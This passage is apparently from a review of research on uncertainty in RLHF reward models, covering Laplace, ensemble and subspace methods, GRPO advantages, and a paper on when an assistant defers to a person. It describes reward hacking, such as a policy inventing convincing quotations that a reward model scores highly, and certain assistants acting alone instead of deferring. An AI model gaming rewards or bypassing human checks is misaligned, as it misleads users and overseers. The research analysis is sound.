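where $\lambda$ is the prior precision of each weight. The variance of a score difference is then $(z_1 - z_2)^\top H^{-1} (z_1 - z_2)$, where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the embeddings of the two responses. This is the Laplace posterior variance of a Gaussian process with a linear preference kernel.

With two features, accuracy and flattery, and $\lambda = 1$, one answer about a pair that differs by (2, −1) reduces the variance for similar pairs from 5 to 2.6. The variance for pairs that differ by (1, 2) stays at 5, because (1, 2) is perpendicular to (2, −1).

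Yang and colleagues instead apply the Laplace approximation to LoRA adapters, which are small trainable matrices added to the frozen weights throughout a network. The gradient of the score with respect to the adapter weights replaces the embedding. Ensembles avoid these matrix calculations by training several reward models, or several final layers, from different random starting points and measuring how much their scores disagree. Dropout produces a similar spread from one network by randomly switching off some of its units.

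### Choosing the best of many responses

Yang and colleagues tested the penalties in a simulation. A reward model with 7 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, labelled pairs of responses in place of people. They then trained a reward model with 70 million parameters on those labels. A language model generated 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the researchers estimated the score that the large reward model would give to whichever response the small one scored highest, for any number of responses sampled from the 12,500.

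With the standard small reward model, the large model's rating first rose with the number of responses and then fell. Both penalties reduced this over-optimisation and performed similarly, but the variance penalty was more robust when $k$ was large. Averaging several small reward models also did much better than using one, and adding the Laplace penalty to the ensemble improved it further.

The combined method divides the average variance of its members by the number of members, which assumes that their errors are independent. Five members with a variance of 1 each would get a combined variance of 0.2, even though all five learned from the same comparisons.

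The small reward model had a hundredth as many parameters as the model it imitated, so it made many mistakes that could be exploited. Yang and colleagues conclude that the benefit extends to reinforcement learning, but they present no results for this.

### Reinforcement learning

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning for language models. GRPO samples several responses to a prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. This result, the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages each response. In one of the paper's examples, a wordy response to a request for a brief tip gets a mistaken score of 20, which raises the average of its group of four to 9. Its advantage is +1.66,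 while a good response with a score of 8 gets −0.15.

Their reward model predicts an interval for each score and converts its width into a noise variance $n_i$. They subtract the average noise variance from the variance of the group's scores to estimate the real variation $S$. The new advantage is

$$\frac{S}{S + n_i} \cdot \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sqrt{S}},$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the group's average score. Suppose the noise variance is 100 for the wordy response and 4 for each of the others. The group's variance is about 44, so $S$ is about 16, and the wordy response's advantage falls to 0.38. But the good response's advantage is now −0.20, because the mistaken score still counts fully in the average. The formula can shrink an advantage but never change its sign, so training still discourages the good response.

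The abstract reports less reward hacking, but the experiments only test predictions on fixed data sets of ratings. For each method, the researchers kept the half of the test responses whose scores were least uncertain and measured how much of the variation in their ratings the model explained.

| Data set | Random half | Best rival method | Pan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.357 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
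| UltraFeedback | 0.563 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.850 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

Selecting responses by uncertainty helped a lot, but the choice among the best methods mattered much less. Pan and colleagues leave tests in reinforcement learning to future work. They also warn that the intervals may become unreliable as training changes the responses, because the coverage guarantee applies only when new responses resemble those used for calibration.

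### Asking more useful questions

Uncertainty can also help choose which responses people compare. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues selected comparisons on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed, but found that this worsened performance on some tasks.

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) uses a last-layer Laplace approximation. The system draws a random reward function from the posterior and picks the response that function scores highest. A setting called $\alpha$ then determines whether it chooses a rival with a high predicted score, one whose chance of losing to the first response is especially uncertain, or a compromise between the two.

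They tested five values of $\alpha$ with a language model of 70 million parameters, and another reward model supplied the answers. The table shows how often the trained reward model predicted the preferred response in new pairs.

| Comparisons used for training | Random pairs | Worst $\alpha$ | Best $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 (average of three runs) | 56.1% | 57.7% | 59.7% |
| 3,500 (one run) | 54.9% | 58.7% | 63.5% |

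Chance may explain part of the larger gain, because it comes from a single run and accuracy with random pairs fell despite more training data. The best setting in that run also chose the rival response purely by its score, so comparing two strong responses may have helped more than measuring uncertainty. The experiment had no control that chose strong responses without a posterior.

Cercola and colleagues also compared their method with a Gaussian process on a standard optimisation problem. With two features, their method's final error was 44% lower on average. With ten features, the Gaussian process ran out of memory after 650 questions. Those questions involve at most 1,300 options, whose covariance matrix takes up only about 14 megabytes, so the implementation probably caused the failure.

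Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, represent uncertainty in every layer without a huge covariance matrix. For a network with 5,000 weights, that matrix would have 25 million entries. They reduce it to 40,000 entries by restricting the weights to combinations of 200 directions. They usually choose these directions from how the weights change during a short initial training run. A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking hidden quantities, then updates the posterior after each answer without revisiting earlier ones.

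In tests on 12 robot-control and navigation tasks, with 60 questions per task and mostly simulated answers, the method predicted preferences as well as or better than four other methods. It was about five times as fast as an ensemble and more than 40 times as fast as sampling the last layer's weights. Expected information gain, the same criterion as BALD, was the only rule for choosing questions that did at least as well as random choice for all five methods.

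These advantages mostly disappeared when the researchers used the reward models to train robots. All the methods produced similar performance, which was about the same as with the true reward or slightly worse. The robots learned from fixed recordings of earlier movements, which probably limited their ability to exploit mistakes in the reward. None of the methods predicted preferences well when the researchers used answers from many real people. Zhou and Biyik also say it is unclear whether the method would work for reward models the size of large language models.

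### The pretrained model matters most

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of measuring uncertainty under the same conditions: a last-layer Laplace approximation, an ensemble of 20 small networks on top of a frozen language model, an ensemble of eight LoRA adapters, and dropout. The researchers used language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, trained on three data sets of about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons each, and tested on RewardBench.

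They call a prediction confident if the intervals around the two scores don't overlap. If a model gets $T$ predictions right and $F$ wrong, of which $T_c$ and $F_c$ are confident, the ranking score is

$$\frac{T_c}{T + 0.2F} - \frac{F_c}{F + 0.2T}.$$

A model that gets 80 of 100 answers right, with 50 confident right answers and 5 confident wrong ones, scores 0.46. It would score 0.40 if it were confident in all 100 answers.

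The last-layer Laplace approximation ranked highest in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks did better on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. When the researchers started from a general-purpose language model, the two methods that keep it frozen did worse than LoRA ensembles and dropout. The frozen-model methods improved greatly when the starting model had already been trained as a reward model on about 26 million comparisons. The researchers conclude that most earlier work on uncertainty could have benefited from starting from a reward model.

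The ranking score also rewards accuracy, so this doesn't mean that uncertainty was unimportant. A model that is right 90% of the time and always confident scores 0.62, while the less accurate model with useful uncertainty estimates scores 0.46. The better starting models had also learned from about 400 times as many comparisons as UltraFeedback contains.

Two simplifications may also have affected the rankings. The intervals ignore the covariance between the two responses' scores, so a model can count as unconfident even when it has little uncertainty about which response is better. The Laplace version also drops the factor $p_i(1 - p_i)$, which is never more than 1/4, so it treats each answer as at least four times as informative as it should. In the example with accuracy and flattery, dropping this factor would make one answer reduce the variance from 5 to 0.83 instead of to 2.6. *RewardUQ*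 doesn't test reinforcement learning, so it can't show which method best prevents over-optimisation.

### When an unfamiliar response looks familiar

Uncertainty calculated from a fixed embedding is only as reliable as the similarities in that embedding. Suppose a language model learns to invent convincing quotations, and a response that contains them has almost the same embedding as an honest response. The reward model then gives both responses nearly the same score and similarly low uncertainty.

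In the opening example, the penalty worked because the model correctly estimated that its scores for odd responses had a standard deviation of 3. If the odd responses had looked similar to the training data and the model had estimated 0.5 instead, a penalty with $k = 1$ would have lowered the luckiest one only from 5.5 to 5.0, still above the best ordinary response at 3.9.

More training comparisons don't necessarily reveal the problem. With a fixed kernel, the posterior variance depends mainly on which comparisons people have answered and hardly at all on whether the model predicted their answers correctly. The reward model could be wrong about every invented quotation without its uncertainty about the next one increasing.

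One remedy is to improve the embedding by training it on preferences, which fits the large effect of the starting model in *RewardUQ*. Another is to estimate uncertainty over more of the network. Yang and colleagues cite a study by Shun Zhang and colleagues in which ensembles of LoRA adapters helped about as much as ensembles of whole models when choosing the best of many responses, while ensembles of last layers helped little.

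Neither remedy is complete. Yang and colleagues also cite Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that a language model can exploit all the members of an ensemble at once, even when each was pretrained separately. Zhou and Biyik's method can represent uncertainty only along the 200 directions it starts with.

An imperfect penalty can still help, as it did in Yang and colleagues' simulation, if the uncertainty estimates are higher for most of the responses that the reward model overrates. Developers can also ask people to compare a random sample of the responses that score highest during training. This could expose the invented quotations even if the reward model gives them low uncertainty.

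### Lack of data and disagreement

A predicted probability of 0.5 can mean that the model has no relevant data, or that it has plenty of data and people disagree. Suppose we start with no idea what share of people prefer response A to response B, so every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The standard deviation of our belief about that share is 0.29, and it falls to 0.14 after ten evenly split answers and 0.016 after 1,000. The predicted probability that the next person will prefer A is 0.5 in all three cases, but after 1,000 answers this is almost entirely because people disagree.

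Penalising a response for lack of data guards against mistakes. But a penalty for disagreement favours responses that nobody minds over ones that some people love and others hate, which may be a reasonable policy but is a value judgement. The intervals in Pan and colleagues' method partly measure disagreement, because the method learns how much ratings vary among similar responses.

A Bradley–Terry model can represent disagreement only as a small score difference. If 60% of people prefer one response, the difference is 0.41, whether most people have weak preferences or two groups have strong, opposing ones. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives each response a mean $r$ and a standard deviation $s$ for the spread of opinion about it. Choices then follow Thurstone's full law with uncorrelated noise, which divides the difference between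 two means by $\sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2}$.

They prove that comparisons alone can't determine these values, because the zero and the unit are arbitrary, as on any utility scale. Without a fixed unit, we can't tell from comparisons how much people disagree in absolute terms.

Comparisons can still show which responses divide people more. Five responses form ten pairs, which is more than the eight unknown values that remain once we fix the zero and the unit. But estimating those values requires many people to compare the same pairs, and reward-model data sets often include each response only once.

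Fang and colleagues fix the scale by adding two yes-or-no labels for each response, which record whether its quality is above a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a high threshold $\tau_2$. Let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the probabilities of "yes", and let $z_1 = \Phi^{-1}(q_1)$ and $z_2 = \Phi^{-1}(q_2)$. Then

$$s = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad r = \tau_1 + s\,z_1.$$

With thresholds at 0 and 1, a response that 98% of people place above the low threshold and 2% place above the high one has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.24, so nearly everyone finds it middling. If the shares are 60% and 40%, the mean is still 0.5 but the standard deviation is 1.97, and opinion is sharply divided.

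On four data sets with divided preferences, Fang and colleagues report better reward models and better results from using them to select responses and train language models. However, their threshold labels came from other reward models or language models acting as judges. A single judge's labels can set the scale, but they don't measure how much people disagree.

### When an assistant should defer to a person

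*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) studies an AI assistant that tries to maximise a person's utility, which it can learn about only from their earlier comparisons. The assistant can carry out a new action x, keep the current option o, or defer to the person, who may choose wrongly between x and o.

Let $m$ and $v$ be the posterior mean and variance of the utility difference $f(x) - f(o)$, and let $\sigma$ be the noise in the person's impression of each option. Their formula for the expected utility of deferring, measured relative to keeping o, simplifies to

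$$m\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{v + 2\sigma^2}}\right) + \frac{v}{\sqrt{v + 2\sigma^2}}\;\phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{v + 2\sigma^2}}\right).$$

Acting at once is worth $m$ and keeping o is worth 0. The table shows the value of deferring when $m = 0.5$, so the assistant should defer when that value is above 0.50.

| Variance $v$ of the utility difference | Person who never errs | Person with $\sigma = 1$ |
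|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 1.07 | 0.93 |

An assistant that is certain of a person's preferences attributes any disagreement to human error. It never defers to a person who sometimes errs, because it expects that deferring can only make things worse. If the person never errs, it considers deferring and acting equally good, but it will act alone if asking takes even a little time or effort. An uncertain assistant has a reason to defer, because the person's choice may correct its mistake.

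Uncertainty is necessary for deference here but not sufficient. With $\sigma = 1$, the assistant defers only when the variance is above about 0.85. If the kernel makes the assistant overconfident, it may act alone when it should ask.

Benavoli and colleagues tested this with 1,000 simulated utility functions and 30 noisy comparisons for each. They compared a point estimate with three approximations of the posterior: Laplace, expectation propagation and a skew Gaussian process. The assistant with the point estimate never deferred. The assistants with the other three sometimes did, and they made broadly similar decisions. The one with the skew Gaussian process came closest to the optimal decisions. Whether an assistant deferred depended much more on having some estimate of uncertainty than on which approximation produced it.

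The result for the point estimate follows from the formula, so the simulation doesn't provide independent evidence for it. The simulated utilities also came from a Gaussian process, the same kind of model the assistant used. Above all, the assistant had no goal except the person's utility, so the argument doesn't show that uncertainty would make a system with other goals defer.

The paper also argues that an assistant must allow for incomplete preferences, in which a person can't rank two options because their criteria conflict. If people have to choose anyway, they may pick differently each time, and the assistant will treat this as error, raising its estimate of $\sigma$. When $m = 0.5$ and $v = 1$, an increase in that estimate from 1 to 2 lowers the value of deferring from 0.53 to 0.41. The assistant then stops consulting the person because it has mistaken conflicting criteria for carelessness.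 Letting people answer "I can't choose" would avoid this.
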